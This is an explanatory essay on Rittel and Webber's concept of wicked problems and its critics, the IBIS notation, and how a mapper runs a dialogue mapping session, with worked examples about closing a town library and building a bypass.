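# Dialogue mapping and structured deliberation for contested policy problems

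## Why some policy problems resist ordinary analysis

Dialogue mapping is a method for running meetings about contested problems, in which a facilitator, called the mapper, diagrams the conversation as it unfolds on a whiteboard or projected screen that everyone can see. The dialogue map shows the questions people raise, the ideas they offer in answer, and the arguments for and against each idea. Its notation is the issue-based information system (IBIS), which the design theorist Horst Rittel invented after finding the usual planning methods inadequate for cities. Jeff Conklin, founder of the CogNexus Institute, built the method on that notation and has taken it to organizations including the World Bank, the United Nations and NASA. In *Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems* (2009), an interview with Karen Christensen, Conklin mostly emphasized the shared display. He said that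 people who can see their own conversation find it easier to focus and to make sense of what they are doing, though he also said the method was no silver bullet.

Conklin had in mind the problems that Rittel called "wicked" when he developed dialogue mapping. The classic account of these problems is Rittel and Webber's *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). Many meetings don't need the method. For example, people who want the shortest route between two towns can look it up, and nobody needs to diagram their reasons.

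### Tame and wicked problems

Rittel taught design and Melvin Webber taught city planning at the University of California, Berkeley. They wrote when Americans were protesting against the highways, schools and renewal schemes that professionals had planned for them. The protests seemed odd, since the professions had never been more competent. They argued that the professions had already solved the problems everybody could agree on, such as paving streets and providing houses with clean water and sewers. Different parts of the public wanted different things from the problems that remained, but planners still approached these as an engineer would.

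An engineer's problem is usually tame, meaning that someone can state it in full and people who know the field can recognise a correct solution. Rittel and Webber's examples are solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown compound, and finding checkmate in five moves, all of which can be hard. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, no stopping rule and no true-or-false solution. Rittel and Webber thought nearly every public policy issue was wicked, including where to put a freeway, how to adjust a tax rate, and what to do about crime. They meant "wicked" as in a malignant growth or a vicious circle, not that the problem is evil. They did morally criticise planners who treat a wicked problem as though it were tame.

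"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (Rittel and Webber, 1973) lists ten properties of "wicked" problems, which are easier to remember as three difficulties. The problem has no definitive definition, no one can prove that a solution is correct, and planners can't try out a solution without real consequences.

Rittel and Webber use poverty to show that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because every way of stating it already points towards a treatment. Poverty partly means low income, which might come from a weak regional economy or from a lack of skills in the workforce. If skills are the trouble, the problem lies somewhere in the schools, and someone has to say where. If poor health is the trouble, the search moves to the health services. If the search stops at mental health care, "improve mental health care" is already the solution in outline, and each further step,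 such as identifying too few community centres or badly trained staff in them, narrows both the problem and the remedy. A wicked problem can also always be called a symptom of a different problem. Street crime may be a symptom of poverty, permissiveness or moral decay, and no rule of logic fixes the level at which to stop. The same problem also admits many explanations, each with its own remedy. People blame street crime on too few police, too many police, weak laws or too many guns. Rittel and Webber thought, exaggerating only a little by their own account, that everyone picks the explanation that suits what they already intend to do.

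Evidence has limited power to correct a mistaken explanation of a policy problem. Suppose a city blames crime on a shortage of police and hires more. Over the next few years arrests rise, and offences rise too, slightly more slowly than the national economy grows. Supporters can cite the arrests as proof that the policy worked. They can also say that crime would otherwise have risen faster, that an unusual influx of criminals spoiled the test, or that it is too soon to tell. Rittel and Webber contrast this with science, where they say a researcher must drop a hypothesis if the predicted effect doesn't appear. Their account of science is somewhat idealised, since scientists also make excuses for theories they favour, but scientists can usually repeat an experiment, which the city can't do.

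Nobody can certify that an answer to such a problem is correct, for four reasons. First, there is no stopping rule. A chess player knows when a puzzle is solved, but a planner stops when time, money or patience runs out. Second, people judge the result as better or worse, or good enough, according to their interests and values, and nobody has the authority to rule it correct. Third, no test is immediate or final, because consequences spread for years and a late one can outweigh all the early benefits. Fourth, nobody can list all the possible solutions, or even all the permissible moves. For street crime, Rittel and Webber list disarming the police, repealing the laws that define certain acts as crimes, and giving free loot to would-be thieves. The last is a joke, but no rule excludes it as the rules of chess exclude moving a rook diagonally.

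The remaining three properties concern practice. Every attempt counts, because a city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then take it away. Lessons from elsewhere may not transfer, because each wicked problem is essentially unique. A city planning a subway may resemble San Francisco in most respects but differ in a decisive one, such as commuter habits. Finally, planners have no right to be wrong, because the people living beside a freeway that was a mistake have no reason to forgive them as scientists forgive a colleague whose hypothesis fails.

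### Why understanding cannot come first

When Rittel and Webber wrote, systems engineering textbooks opened with a list of phases: understand the problem, gather information, analyse it, and work out a solution. They held that this order is impossible for a wicked problem, where "one cannot first understand, then solve". Understanding a problem requires gathering information about it. The information about a problem such as poverty is endless, so the person gathering it needs some idea of what is relevant. That depends on which solutions they have in mind, since someone considering clinics asks about illness, while someone considering job training asks about skills. A complete description of the problem would therefore require a list of every conceivable solution in advance, and no such list exists for a wicked problem.

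The same reasoning applies to more mathematical methods. An optimisation model searches a set of options for the one that scores best on some measure, within some constraints. The search is a tame problem even when it is hard, but the analyst must first choose the options, constraints and measure, and that choice is the wicked part. For example, a model that scores freeway routes by driving time saved would leave out the effect on a neighbourhood that the road cuts in two, unless someone had argued for including it.

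Rittel and Webber proposed treating planning as an argumentative process rather than a series of phases. Participants propose, criticise and revise accounts of the problem and its solution, so that the two develop together. Dialogue mapping rests on this premise, but the 1973 article offers little else by way of method. In *Forty years of wicked problems literature*, the political scientist Brian Head (2019) remarks that the article criticised the rational planning of its day but never developed a clear account of how to do better. Dialogue mapping is one way to conduct an argumentative process in a meeting.

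The main evidence in *Wicked Problems and Social Complexity* (Conklin, 2001) on how people approach unfamiliar problems is a 1980s study at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American research company. Researchers asked experienced designers of integrated circuits to design the control system for an office building's elevators, which none of them had done before, and to think aloud while they worked. The researchers videotaped the sessions and classified what each designer was attending to from moment to moment. The designers jumped almost at once to questions such as which processors to use, went back to the requirements, and jumped again, whereas prevailing theory predicted that they would work in order from requirements to details. A demand for "high reliability" quickly led to the idea of a network of processors, which then drove the rest of the design. The designers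 were still revising their understanding of the problem near the end.

This supports the premise, but less directly than Conklin suggests when he extends it to virtually all problem solving. The designers worked alone from a one-page brief, and Conklin does not report whether those who moved between understanding and solving more often produced better designs. Designing an elevator controller is also a much tamer problem than poverty. If experts mix understanding and solving even there, the mixing cannot be unique to wicked problems. It looks more like what competent people do with any unfamiliar problem. That supports using a method that lets a meeting move back and forth in the same way, but slightly weakens the case for putting social problems in a class of their own.

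### Shared understanding

Groups add a further difficulty that Conklin calls social complexity, meaning the number of parties involved and how much they differ. A lone designer who has not understood the problem usually feels some doubt. Conklin observes that when a group has not understood it, its members are each certain that their own version of the problem is right. Sometimes they don't notice that their versions differ, and sometimes they fight over a word. In one joint project, the agencies struggled for a long time over the mission statement because some said "unmanned aerial vehicles" and others said "remotely piloted aircraft".

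Conklin's remedy is shared understanding, which he says does not require the parties to agree, even about what the problem is. They need to understand each other's positions "well enough to have intelligent dialogue" about their different interpretations. That standard is vague, but a meeting could check whether each party can state the problem and the others' positions in a way the others accept. If one city councillor blames street crime on too little policing and another blames a lack of jobs, they have shared understanding when each can explain the other's view and reasons to the other's satisfaction. They may still vote on opposite sides. A committee can also agree without shared understanding, as when it votes unanimously for "safer streets" while half of it expects patrols and the other half expects youth clubs. Such agreement tends to break down when somebody has to write the budget.

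Conklin does not always separate shared understanding from agreement. In the interview with Christensen, he also treats *agreeing* on what the problem is as the crux of effective action, and he describes shared understanding as a precursor to shared commitment. That may be so, but it is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. People who understand each other's positions exactly may find that they want incompatible things. Rittel and Webber expected this to be common. They wrote that in a society with many publics, what solves a problem for one group creates a problem for another, and we have no theory for deciding whose ends should win.

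Conklin gives a more hopeful example from training managers at a utility company who were furious about a new policy for evaluating staff. As an exercise, they spent an hour and a half designing a better one, and by the end they had decided that the problem was very hard, given the legal and organisational constraints, and that the human resources department had done a pretty good job. This is a trainer's recollection of one afternoon, and everyone in the room was on the same side. Still, it illustrates the mechanism he has in mind, since the managers came to understand the problem by trying to solve it and stopped blaming the other department.

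### Objections to the concept

The concept of the wicked problem has been influential in the study of public policy, though a number of scholars in that field regret its influence. Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing ‘wickedness’*, reject the concept on philosophical and practical grounds. They argue that what people call wickedness is better described as the distance between the parties inquiring into a problem. This distance is mainly political and is found in ideas, interests, institutions and practices. A problem becomes highly intractable only when the parties explicitly keep wide distances open, so that they cannot reach even partial answers. Practitioners cope by working on sub-questions, closing some and opening others, until they have something they can act on.

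A later workshop paper by Hoppe and Turnbull, *The politicality of problem structuring*, makes the philosophical half of the case more clearly. They say a problem is a gap between how things are and how they ought to be, and someone has to judge that the gap exists. Problems are therefore judgments about situations rather than objects with a fixed set of properties, whether ten or some other number. Hoppe and Turnbull draw on the economist Herbert Simon, who held that most problems start out ill-structured and become well-structured only after professionals have done the long work of breaking them down. On this view, people make problems tame, and a surprise or a shift in power can undo that. They instead sort problems by how certain the relevant knowledge is and how far people agree on values. A dispute can involve uncertain facts, disagreement over values, both, or neither.

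Some of the critics' complaints are weak. They say that Rittel and Webber meant "wicked" partly in the moral sense, which the 1973 article expressly denies. They also say that others had already recognised such problems. An older book by David Braybrooke and Charles Lindblom supports this claim, but of the works the critics cite, Simon's appeared in the same year as Rittel and Webber's article and another appeared a year later. Their main complaint is stronger, because Rittel and Webber do call planning problems "inherently wicked", which suggests that wickedness is a property of the problem itself. Yet Rittel and Webber also argue that the analyst's world view has the most influence on how a problem is explained, which is close to the critics' own view.

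Hoppe and Turnbull's treatment of power should worry a mapper more. They distinguish "puzzling", or finding out what the problem is, from "powering", or getting enough support to act, and they complain that scholars focus too much on puzzling. Dialogue mapping consists almost entirely of puzzling. If a dispute persists because someone benefits from it, a clear diagram of the arguments does not remove that benefit.

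For *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, Peters and Tarpey (2019) surveyed policy experts, who saw few if any policy problems as having all the attributes of a wicked problem. They concluded that the concept does not seem useful for strictly classifying problems, though knowing which attributes a problem has can still help people understand it and design a response. A survey of perceptions cannot show what the problems are really like, and experts may be too confident about their own fields. But on Hoppe and Turnbull's view, perceptions are most of what there is to measure. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly all public policy issues are wicked, if being wicked means having all ten properties.

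Some of the ten properties seem too strong as written. Governments do reverse changes in tax rates, one of Rittel and Webber's own examples, even if the reversal has drawbacks. Conklin repeats the warning that every solution is a one-shot operation, yet advises people with wicked problems to run experiments, launch pilot programmes and test prototypes. That advice is sound, and it would make little sense if people could not learn by trial and error. *The wicked, wicked problems*, a commentary from the Institute for Futures Studies, traces the whole concept to an outdated pessimism about the social sciences. It accepts that templates and simple rules will not easily solve complex problems, but argues that the idea of wickedness has made it harder to see how to make progress.

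Conklin cuts the ten properties of wicked problems to six, calls them "more descriptive than definitional", and says that most problems have degrees of wickedness. Putting a man on the moon was wicked in many of its parts, but its goal never changed and everyone could see when NASA had reached it. Conklin also conceded to Christensen that no diagnostic can show a problem to be "definitely wicked". *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems* instead treats wicked and tame problems as different types of difficulty rather than points on a scale, so no amount of one adds up to the other.

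Head defends the concept in roughly the reduced form that Conklin arrived at. He would drop the binary, place problems on a continuum or in a typology, and stop treating wicked ones as a special category that needs special procedures. He thinks planners still need the concept's warnings that the definition of a problem implies a remedy, that more data will not settle a difference of values, and that the realistic aim is to manage the issue rather than solve it. His own example is poverty. People who see it as a shortage of individual skill and motivation propose training, while people who see it as a product of the economic system propose social security and employment programmes. In an earlier article, *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, Newman and Head (2017) make a similar case about the science-heavy disputes over climate change, genetically modified food and hydraulic fracturing.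 Each has wicked tendencies however much scientific information decision-makers have, so giving them more is unlikely to be enough.

Head is as realistic about politics as the critics are. He notes that some leaders would rather inflame a conflict than resolve it, and that governments sometimes override dissent. In practice, his position seems to differ from Turnbull and Hoppe's only in its use of the word "wicked."

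### What the method needs

Dialogue mapping doesn't depend on the strong concept of a wicked problem, in which each problem is unique and its consequences never end. It requires that people disagree about what the problem is, knowingly or not, and that the disagreement affects what they would do. They must also want to be understood, which is why the point about power matters here. Conklin's list of wicked problems includes "What should our mission statement be?" This question belongs on the list because people will answer it from different ideas of what the organisation is for, not because its consequences are as irreversible as those of poverty.

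Giving up the strong concept weakens the case against further study. If a problem is entirely wicked, study will not settle it, and Conklin can say that "pure study amounts to procrastination". That no longer follows if all one knows is that people disagree about the problem. Part of the disagreement may be factual, and then the right response is to stop talking and send someone to find out. Most contested problems are probably mixed in this way, whether the dispute is about a freeway or AI strategy. The freeway dispute includes a traffic forecast, which engineers can check against the counts, and a question about whose neighbourhood should carry the road, which engineering can't settle. A map that records these as two separate questions helps the group see which one to take to the engineers.

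## The notation: questions, ideas and arguments

Rittel included factual questions in IBIS from the start. He and Werner Kunz developed the notation and described it in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (Kunz and Rittel, 1970), three years before the article on wicked problems appeared. They proposed it for agencies, committees and planning groups that had to settle on a plan. The paper's abstract, reproduced in CogNexus Institute's *Horst Rittel's Legacy*, lists six elements: topics, issues, questions of fact, positions, arguments and model problems. An issue is a question in dispute, and a position is an answer that somebody gives to it. Conklin calls issues "questions" and positions "ideas".

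### From paper to the projected screen

The first versions ran on paper. Three were already on trial in 1970, at least two of them in government agencies. Eight to Late's *From information to knowledge* (2014), a practitioner's blog post, quotes Kunz and Rittel on how a group used one. The group began with a "trigger phrase" such as "Tax Reform" or "Urban Renewal in Baltimore". Members raised issues, took positions and argued until they had convinced their opponents or a formal procedure decided the matter. They often sent questions of fact to experts, but anyone could dispute an expert's answer, which then became a new issue. In the freeway dispute, the group could ask the engineers for a traffic forecast and then end up arguing about how fast the city will grow.

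Conklin put the diagram on a computer. In *gIBIS*, Conklin and Begeman (1987) presented a graphical version for teams of designers, and they published another paper on it in 1988. The 1988 paper's title includes the phrase "exploratory policy discussion", but Eight to Late notes that the paper is more about design rationale, the record of why designers built something as they did, including the options they rejected.

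Researchers hoped that designers would record their own reasoning as they worked. Conklin, Selvin and colleagues (2003), in *Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking*, recall that this mostly failed. Users had to split each thought into pieces and give each piece a type and a name, which seemed to interrupt their thinking, and they found the resulting structures hard to change. Conklin's commercial program, QuestMap, came out in the early 1990s, and a few organisations used it heavily before market pressures ended it. With its successor, Compendium, one trained person handles the notation while everyone else talks. Wiley published Conklin's book about that person's skill, *Dialogue Mapping*, in 2005, according to *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, 2005), a report Conklin co-wrote.

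### The grammar

IBIS now has three basic kinds of node: questions, ideas and arguments, which are either pros or cons. Compendium draws them as question marks, light bulbs, and plus or minus signs. Eight to Late gives the grammar in three rules:

- A question can stand alone or attach to any other node, including another question.
- An idea can attach only to a question.
- An argument can attach only to an idea.

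Suppose a town is discussing the lorries on its high street, and someone proposes a bypass. "It would cut the allotments in two" is a con. "Ban lorries at night instead" is a rival idea, though it sounds like an objection, so it belongs under the same question as the bypass. If the mapper filed it as a con, nobody could attach pros and cons to the ban.

The most important rule is that every idea must answer a question, because until people know the question, they can't tell what the alternatives are or which arguments count. "Build a bypass" might answer "How can we get lorries off the high street?", in which case it competes with the night-time ban. If it answers "How should we spend the transport grant?", it competes with new buses. The same con can also matter more under one question than the other. If a bypass would take ten years to build, it can't be funded by a grant that expires in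 three, but people who have lived with the lorries for forty years may find the wait tolerable.

The rule also requires the mapper to write the question down, so critics can object if its wording favours one remedy. But speakers seldom state the question themselves. The mapper has to ask for it or guess, and a bad guess can bias the whole discussion.

IBIS users have not always followed the rule about arguments. Noble and Rittel's *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design* (1988) allowed an argument to support or oppose another argument as well as a position. Suppose someone gives "It would shorten journeys" as a pro for the bypass, and someone else replies that new traffic would soon fill the road. Under Noble and Rittel's rule, the mapper can attach the reply directly to the pro. Under the stricter rule, the mapper attaches a question to the pro, such as "How long would the time saving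 last?", and enters the reply as one answer. This takes two nodes instead of one, which is a real drawback in a fast exchange, but it leaves room for a third answer, for example that the saving would last if the town closed the old road to through traffic. The looser rule makes it easy for two people to keep rebutting each other without ever stating what they disagree about.

The software does not enforce either version. Buckingham Shum and colleagues say that Compendium lets users join any two nodes with any type of link, so it is up to mappers to follow the grammar. Mappers have also simplified the links. The Electronic Labyrinth's *IBIS* describes a hypertext version with nine link types, including "specializes", "generalizes" and "replaces", whereas links in Compendium usually just mean "responds to". Someone drawing a map while other people talk has little time to decide whether one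 issue generalises another or replaces it.

### Kinds of question

All questions look alike on a map, but they call for different kinds of answer. Rittel's 1987 conference paper *The Reasoning of Designers* lists the four kinds of question that designers face most often: what is or will be the case, why it is the case, what they should accomplish, and how they could accomplish it.

Two other kinds of question are useful in practice: what criteria to use when choosing, and what a term means. Questions, Options and Criteria (QOC), a notation related to IBIS, gives criteria their own node type. In Eight to Late's paraphrase, Kunz and Rittel thought that what a word means in a particular discussion matters more than its formal definition. A group can record that meaning as an answer to "What do we mean by this?"

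| What the question asks | Example | What helps to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What is or will be the case | How many lorries will use the high street in ten years? | Counts and forecasts |
| Why it is the case | Why has lorry traffic grown? | Evidence about causes |
| What to accomplish | Should quick journeys or quiet streets come first? | Argument about values |
| How to accomplish it | How could we get lorries off the high street? | Inventing and comparing options |
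| By what criteria to choose | How should we compare the routes? | Agreement on standards |
| What a term means | What do we mean by "congested"? | Asking the people who use the word |

The usual opening question, "What should we do about this?", covers both aims and means. It is a good place to start because almost anything people say will fit somewhere beneath it, but a group that disagrees about its aims will also need a separate question about them.

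Rittel gives an example of people confusing these questions. A planner learns that 58% of the population want a freeway and concludes that the city should provide one. The planner has treated the answer to a factual question as the answer to a question about what to do. The conclusion also depends on the principle that everyone should get what the majority say they want, which people can reasonably dispute. Another planner sees that demand for electricity is growing by 7% a year and concludes that eight new nuclear plants are necessary, though it might be possible to reduce the demand.

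The German word for this is *Sachzwang*, roughly "the compulsion of facts". Rittel thought planners and politicians liked it because it relieved them of responsibility. On a map, the 58% becomes a pro under "Build the freeway". Someone can then attach the question "How much should majority opinion count?", and people who live on the route can add cons.

A discussion also goes wrong when some people are asking whether to do something and others are asking how. If half a committee is choosing a route for the bypass while the other half doubts that the town needs one, the doubts seem like sabotage to the people choosing a route, while the doubters feel that the decision has already been made. Recording "whether" and "how" as separate questions on the map lets the committee continue discussing both.

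Arguments about definitions are harder to notice. An engineer says the high street isn't congested and cites average speeds. A shopkeeper says it is, because customers can't find anywhere to park. They can argue all evening, each thinking the other has the facts wrong. If the mapper asks what they mean by "congested", the engineer will talk about traffic speed and the shopkeeper about parking, which are two separate problems.

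Rittel also listed the questions designers ask about a single proposal: will it work, will they have what it requires, what side effects will it have, do the advantages outweigh the disadvantages, and is there a better way? Many of the answers become pros and cons, but some start a new branch. If the bypass needs land that the town doesn't own, the group can drop the idea or ask how to get the land. That new question then gets its own ideas and arguments while the original one stays open.

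Rittel used the term "meta-issues" for background questions such as whether the problem is only a symptom of a larger one and whether it is time to stop deliberating. In meetings, people often raise these as complaints that the discussion is going nowhere. A mapper can record such a complaint as an ordinary question.

### Turning a paragraph into a map

Suppose a councillor makes this speech at a budget meeting:

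> We have to close the Mill Road library. Hardly anyone borrows books there any more, and it needs a new roof, which would cost £200,000. People say pensioners go there for company, but they could get that in a café. The only question is how soon we can sell the site.

Buckingham Shum and colleagues describe four tasks that software designers had to manage while learning QOC. They had to separate points that a speaker had run together, decide each one's type, name it briefly, and link it to the rest. The same tasks work as steps for mapping the speech, though in a live meeting the mapper has to do them more or less at once.

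The speech contains seven points: closing the library, the low borrowing, the cost of the roof, the pensioners' company, the café, selling the site, and the timing of the sale. Closing the library is an idea, even though the councillor says "have to". The low borrowing is a pro. The pensioners' company is a con, which the councillor mentions in order to dismiss it. The cost of the roof is a con for a rival idea, repairing the building and staying there, which the councillor has rejected without stating. It is not a second pro for closing the library, so if somebody later suggests moving the library into the school, the cost of the roof is no reason to prefer closing it to moving it.

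The mapper now needs to find the question that closing the library would answer. The councillor hasn't asked it, so the question is hidden. The mapper might write down "What should we do about the Mill Road library?", which allows for closing, repairing or moving it, and ask the councillor whether that is the right question. The more obvious "Should we close the library?" allows only yes or no and would divide the room into two camps, while "How should the council save money?" would bring in the whole budget. If the councillor answers that the real issue is money, that wider question belongs on the map too.

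Another hidden question lies behind the borrowing figures, which support closing the library only if its purpose is to lend books. The mapper can attach "What should the library provide?" to that pro. The café also needs a question, because the strict grammar does not allow it to attach directly to the con about pensioners. The mapper could use "Where else could they find company?", which also allows other answers, such as the church hall.

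The councillor's last sentence contains a loaded question, one that assumes the answer to another question still in dispute. Anyone who replies "by March" has accepted that the library will close and that the council will sell the site. Leaving the question out would be unfair, since the council may well need the answer, but the mapper can split it into two questions. "What should happen to the site if the library closes?" attaches to the idea of closing, and people can answer it with selling, leasing or converting the building into flats. "How soon could the council sell it?" then attaches to the idea of selling, with all its assumptions visible above it.

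The labels also need care. "Low usage" is shorter than "Few people borrow books", but it would be wrong because the pensioners use the building.

Compendium can export a map as an indented outline. In that form, the speech looks like this:

- Question: What should we do about the Mill Road library?
  - Idea: Close it
    - Pro: Few people borrow books there
      - Question: What should the library provide?
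    - Con: Pensioners go there for company
      - Question: Where else could they find company?
        - Idea: In a café
    - Question: What should happen to the site if the library closes?
      - Idea: Sell it
        - Question: How soon could the council sell it?
  - Idea: Repair it and stay there
    - Con: A new roof would cost £200,000

The councillor asked only the last of the five questions. The mapper added the other four, which is a lot to add to someone else's speech, so the councillor has to check the result.

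### The same paragraph as an argument map

Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using computer-aided argument mapping to teach reasoning*, put the main claim at the top of an argument map, the reasons and objections beneath it, and further reasons and objections beneath those. Each box holds one complete sentence that could be true or false. In a map of the speech, the top box holds the conclusion, "The council should close the Mill Road library." The map leaves out the question about timing because questions can't be true or false.

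The low borrowing goes underneath as a reason, but it needs a second premise. Davies and colleagues teach that every argument has at least two premises that work together, called co-premises, and that speakers often leave one unstated. They offer two rules for finding it. The Rabbit Rule, named after the rabbit pulled out of a hat, says that every term in the conclusion must occur in a premise. The Holding Hands Rule says that any term in a premise that is not in the conclusion must also occur in another premise.

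The stated premise is "Hardly anyone borrows books from the Mill Road library." It mentions the library but not what the council should close, so by the Rabbit Rule that has to come from the missing premise. The conclusion doesn't mention borrowing, so by the Holding Hands Rule the missing premise has to. The missing premise is therefore something like "The council should close any library from which hardly anyone borrows books." This looks doubtful once written out, since it would mean closing a library that was full every day of people using the computers. The same weakness appeared in the IBIS map as an open question about what the library should provide, but in the argument map it is a claim that the councillor has to defend or give up.

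The roof shows more clearly that IBIS leaves out how premises combine into a single reason. The cost supports closing the library only if the council can't afford £200,000 and should close any library that it can't afford to repair. If the council has the money, this reason fails even if the estimate is accurate, but the argument from borrowing is unaffected. An argument map groups the three premises to show that the reason depends on all of them. An IBIS map would list the cost of the roof and the council's finances as two separate cons, as though each counted by itself.

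The café is awkward to map in both notations. The councillor doesn't deny that pensioners go to the library for company, only that closing it would leave them without any. This is an objection to an inference rather than to a stated premise. Reasoning Lab's *Mapping Inference Objections*, an online tutorial, recommends writing out the assumption that connects the premise to the conclusion and objecting to that. Here the assumption is "If the library closes, the pensioners will lose their company," and the café goes beneath it as an objection. In the IBIS map the café is only an answer to a question about where else they could go, so a reader has to work out that a good answer would weaken the con above it.

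Neither notation measures how strong an argument is. Six trivial pros on an IBIS map can look more impressive than one decisive con. Argument-mapping software doesn't check whether an argument is valid either, as Davies and colleagues point out, but a map that separates the reasons and spells out their premises lets a reader judge each step. They find that students who read a debate in prose tend to count the bad arguments on each side, when only the strongest matter. Rittel was more pessimistic about how much reasoning can settle. He thought a designer's final judgment may rest on the pros and cons but cannot be derived from them, and that how people make up their minds is "beyond reasoning". That seems too strong. If an argument map shows that a reason doesn't support its conclusion, anyone who relied on that reason should reconsider.

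An argument map has one claim at the top, so repairing or moving the library can appear only as part of an objection to closing it, or on a separate map. Everyone has to accept that claim as the subject, which is a serious drawback for contested problems because people often haven't agreed on the subject. Argument maps are also slow to make. Davies and colleagues say that students need a great deal of practice before they can accurately reconstruct an argument with several layers from raw text, and few groups would wait during a meeting while someone applied the Rabbit Rule to every remark.

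IBIS is therefore the better choice while people are still talking, proposing new options, or unsure whether they are discussing the same problem. An argument map is better for a fixed text, such as a consultant's report, or when a decision depends on one piece of reasoning. A group can also use one after the other. If the choice about Mill Road depended on whether the council could afford the roof, somebody could draw an argument map of that one con before the next meeting.

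## Running a dialogue mapping session

A dialogue mapper has to keep up with the conversation while everyone in the room can see any mistakes, whereas someone drawing an argument map between meetings can take all week. Suppose the council brings in a mapper for an evening meeting about the Mill Road library, with councillors, library staff, residents and a finance officer.

Some of the most useful evidence on how these sessions go wrong comes from moderated discussions that did not use an IBIS map. The rest of the advice follows from the notation and from common sense about meetings, and has not been tested as a procedure.

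### Preparing the session

The opening question should be broad enough to cover everyone's view. The mapper can test a draft by phoning a few people who disagree and asking each what the meeting is about. "What should we do about the Mill Road library?" covers the views of the councillor who wants to close it and the librarian who wants the roof mended, but not those of a finance officer who thinks the meeting is about the council's budget shortfall. The mapper must then either broaden the question or warn the finance officer that the meeting will deal with only part of the problem. The group needn't agree on an agenda or a definition of the problem beforehand, which is why some people call the method "nondirective". But if people think the question is rigged, they will spend the first half hour arguing about it.

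The same phone calls are a good time to ask the meeting's organizer who will make the decision, when, and whether they have already ruled anything out.

The meeting needs people who see the problem differently, including some who would have to carry out the decision or live with it. It also needs to be small, because twelve people in a two-hour meeting get only ten minutes each, and the mapper uses some of that time to check what they said. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, note that organisers of public deliberation often split participants into groups of five to ten, each with a moderator.

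The time needed depends on how much the group has to settle. Conklin's utility managers, who were all on the same side, spent an hour and a half on one staff policy. Harder subjects need several meetings. Draucker, Carrión and colleagues (2025), in *A 4-Site Public Deliberation Project on the Acceptability of Youth Self-Consent*, studied the facilitators of online deliberations in four American cities, where 88 people discussed whether minors should be able to join HIV prevention trials without a parent's consent. Each city's group held four two-hour meetings.

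Those deliberations also show how easily an invitation list can leave out a point of view. In Tampa, a facilitator asked whether people outside the group might see things differently. A participant replied that everyone there had come for much the same reason, and that plenty of parents would not want their children in any research on HIV. A mapper can record that as a con, but it is a guess about what those parents think, and none of them are there to correct the wording. It would be better to invite some of them to the next session.

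The mapper should have no stake in the outcome and should not also chair the meeting. The chair decides who speaks and keeps order, which leaves the mapper free to listen. Separating the jobs also prevents one person from controlling both the conversation and its record.

Spada and Vreeland's experiment suggests how much a partisan in that position could shift a vote. In groups of about five, 107 students in a political science class discussed their course's writing and exam requirements, then held a binding vote. They did not know they were in an experiment. Some moderators stayed neutral, while others argued for one of the two options. Under neutral moderators, 17% of students voted for the less popular writing requirement. Spada and Vreeland estimate that its share was about 20 percentage points higher when the moderator argued for it, and they found an effect of similar size for the less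 popular exam.

These moderators gave an endorsement and an argument together, so the experiment can't show which swayed the students. They also took sides openly. A mapper can favour an option less openly, by choosing what to write down and where to put it. That might have less influence than open advocacy, or more, since nobody would know to discount it.

Expertise helps a mapper follow the discussion, but it can also give them too much influence over it. A mapper who has never heard of a capital budget will misunderstand the finance officer. However, Spada and Vreeland cite a laboratory experiment in which moderators had more influence when participants thought them more expert. An outsider who has read the papers is probably the best choice. If the council has to use its own staff, somebody from another department will do, as long as they hand over the keyboard whenever they want to give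 an opinion.

In an in-person session, everyone, including the mapper, should be able to read the display. It helps to put the chairs in an arc facing it, because people seated around a table will talk across the table and give the map little attention.

Online, the mapper can share a screen, but participants also have the faces and the chat to look at. The map is even easier to ignore when people take part at different times. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (Perrault and Zhang, 2019) describes a three-week discussion of population policy among 510 Singaporeans, on a forum that also displayed a map of the posts. The average participant viewed 84 posts but clicked on the map only about once. People can read a map without clicking on it, but this is still little use for something that took so much work. In half of the groups, moderators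 spent at least two hours a day building the map by hand, greeting newcomers and policing posts. Participants in those groups thought slightly less of the process, though the study can't show whether the map contributed to this. A mapper working online should therefore keep referring to the map aloud and asking people to look at particular parts of it.

Compendium is free and still available to download, but nobody actively maintains it. An ordinary outliner or diagram program will do if it lets the mapper move a branch together with everything attached to it. Sticky notes on a wall are fine for a short meeting, and some facilitators prefer to avoid computers because they affect how a group behaves. But if someone points out that twenty notes belong under a different question, the mapper has to move them all by hand.

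### Listening, writing and checking

The mapper repeats four steps throughout the session: listen until the speaker has made a point, decide what type of node it is, write it down briefly in the speaker's own words, and ask the speaker whether that is what they meant. If the speaker makes several points at once, the mapper asks them to pause and takes the points one at a time.

Suppose the map already contains the councillor's speech, including the con that pensioners go to the library for company and the suggestion that they could find it in a café. A resident says that since her husband died, Tuesday mornings at the library are the only time she talks to anybody, and that nobody can sit in a café for three hours on a state pension. The mapper adds "Sitting in a café costs money" as a con to the café, reads it out, and asks what is missing. She says the money isn't really the point, because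 the staff at the library know her name. The mapper adds a second con, "Café staff wouldn't know them", then asks about "Pensioners go there for company", the councillor's description of people like her. She would rather it said "For some people it is their only company", so the mapper adds that as a separate con and leaves the councillor's wording alone.

All this might take two minutes, which is slow for a council meeting. But the resident knows that someone has understood her, everyone else has heard the point twice, and the councillor has a stronger objection to answer than the one dismissed in the speech.

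The check is of little use if the speaker just agrees with whatever the mapper has written. During the Tampa deliberations, a participant suggested that teachers could help identify students who would be eligible for a study or might benefit from it. The facilitator replied that teachers could at least comment on whether a student was able to understand and consent, which is a different task. The participant said "I completely agree" and went on to talk about that instead. Draucker and colleagues use the exchange to show how a facilitator's opinion can lead people to agree rather than discuss their own views. A mapper can do this even more easily, because a restatement on the screen looks official. "What have I got wrong?" is a better question than "Is that right?" because it makes a correction the expected answer, but the mapper also has to wait for the reply.

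Only the person who made a point can approve its wording. If a councillor's con says a new roof would cost £200,000 and the finance officer says £120,000, the mapper shouldn't change the councillor's figure. The grammar allows a question on any node, so the mapper attaches "How much would a new roof cost?" to the con and enters both figures as answers. Someone can then find out which is right, and the mapper hasn't taken a side.

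When a remark is hard to classify on the spot, the mapper can put it in a corner of the map as a plain note and sort it out during a break, with help from whoever said it. A few unsorted notes do less harm than a wrong guess that other people build on.

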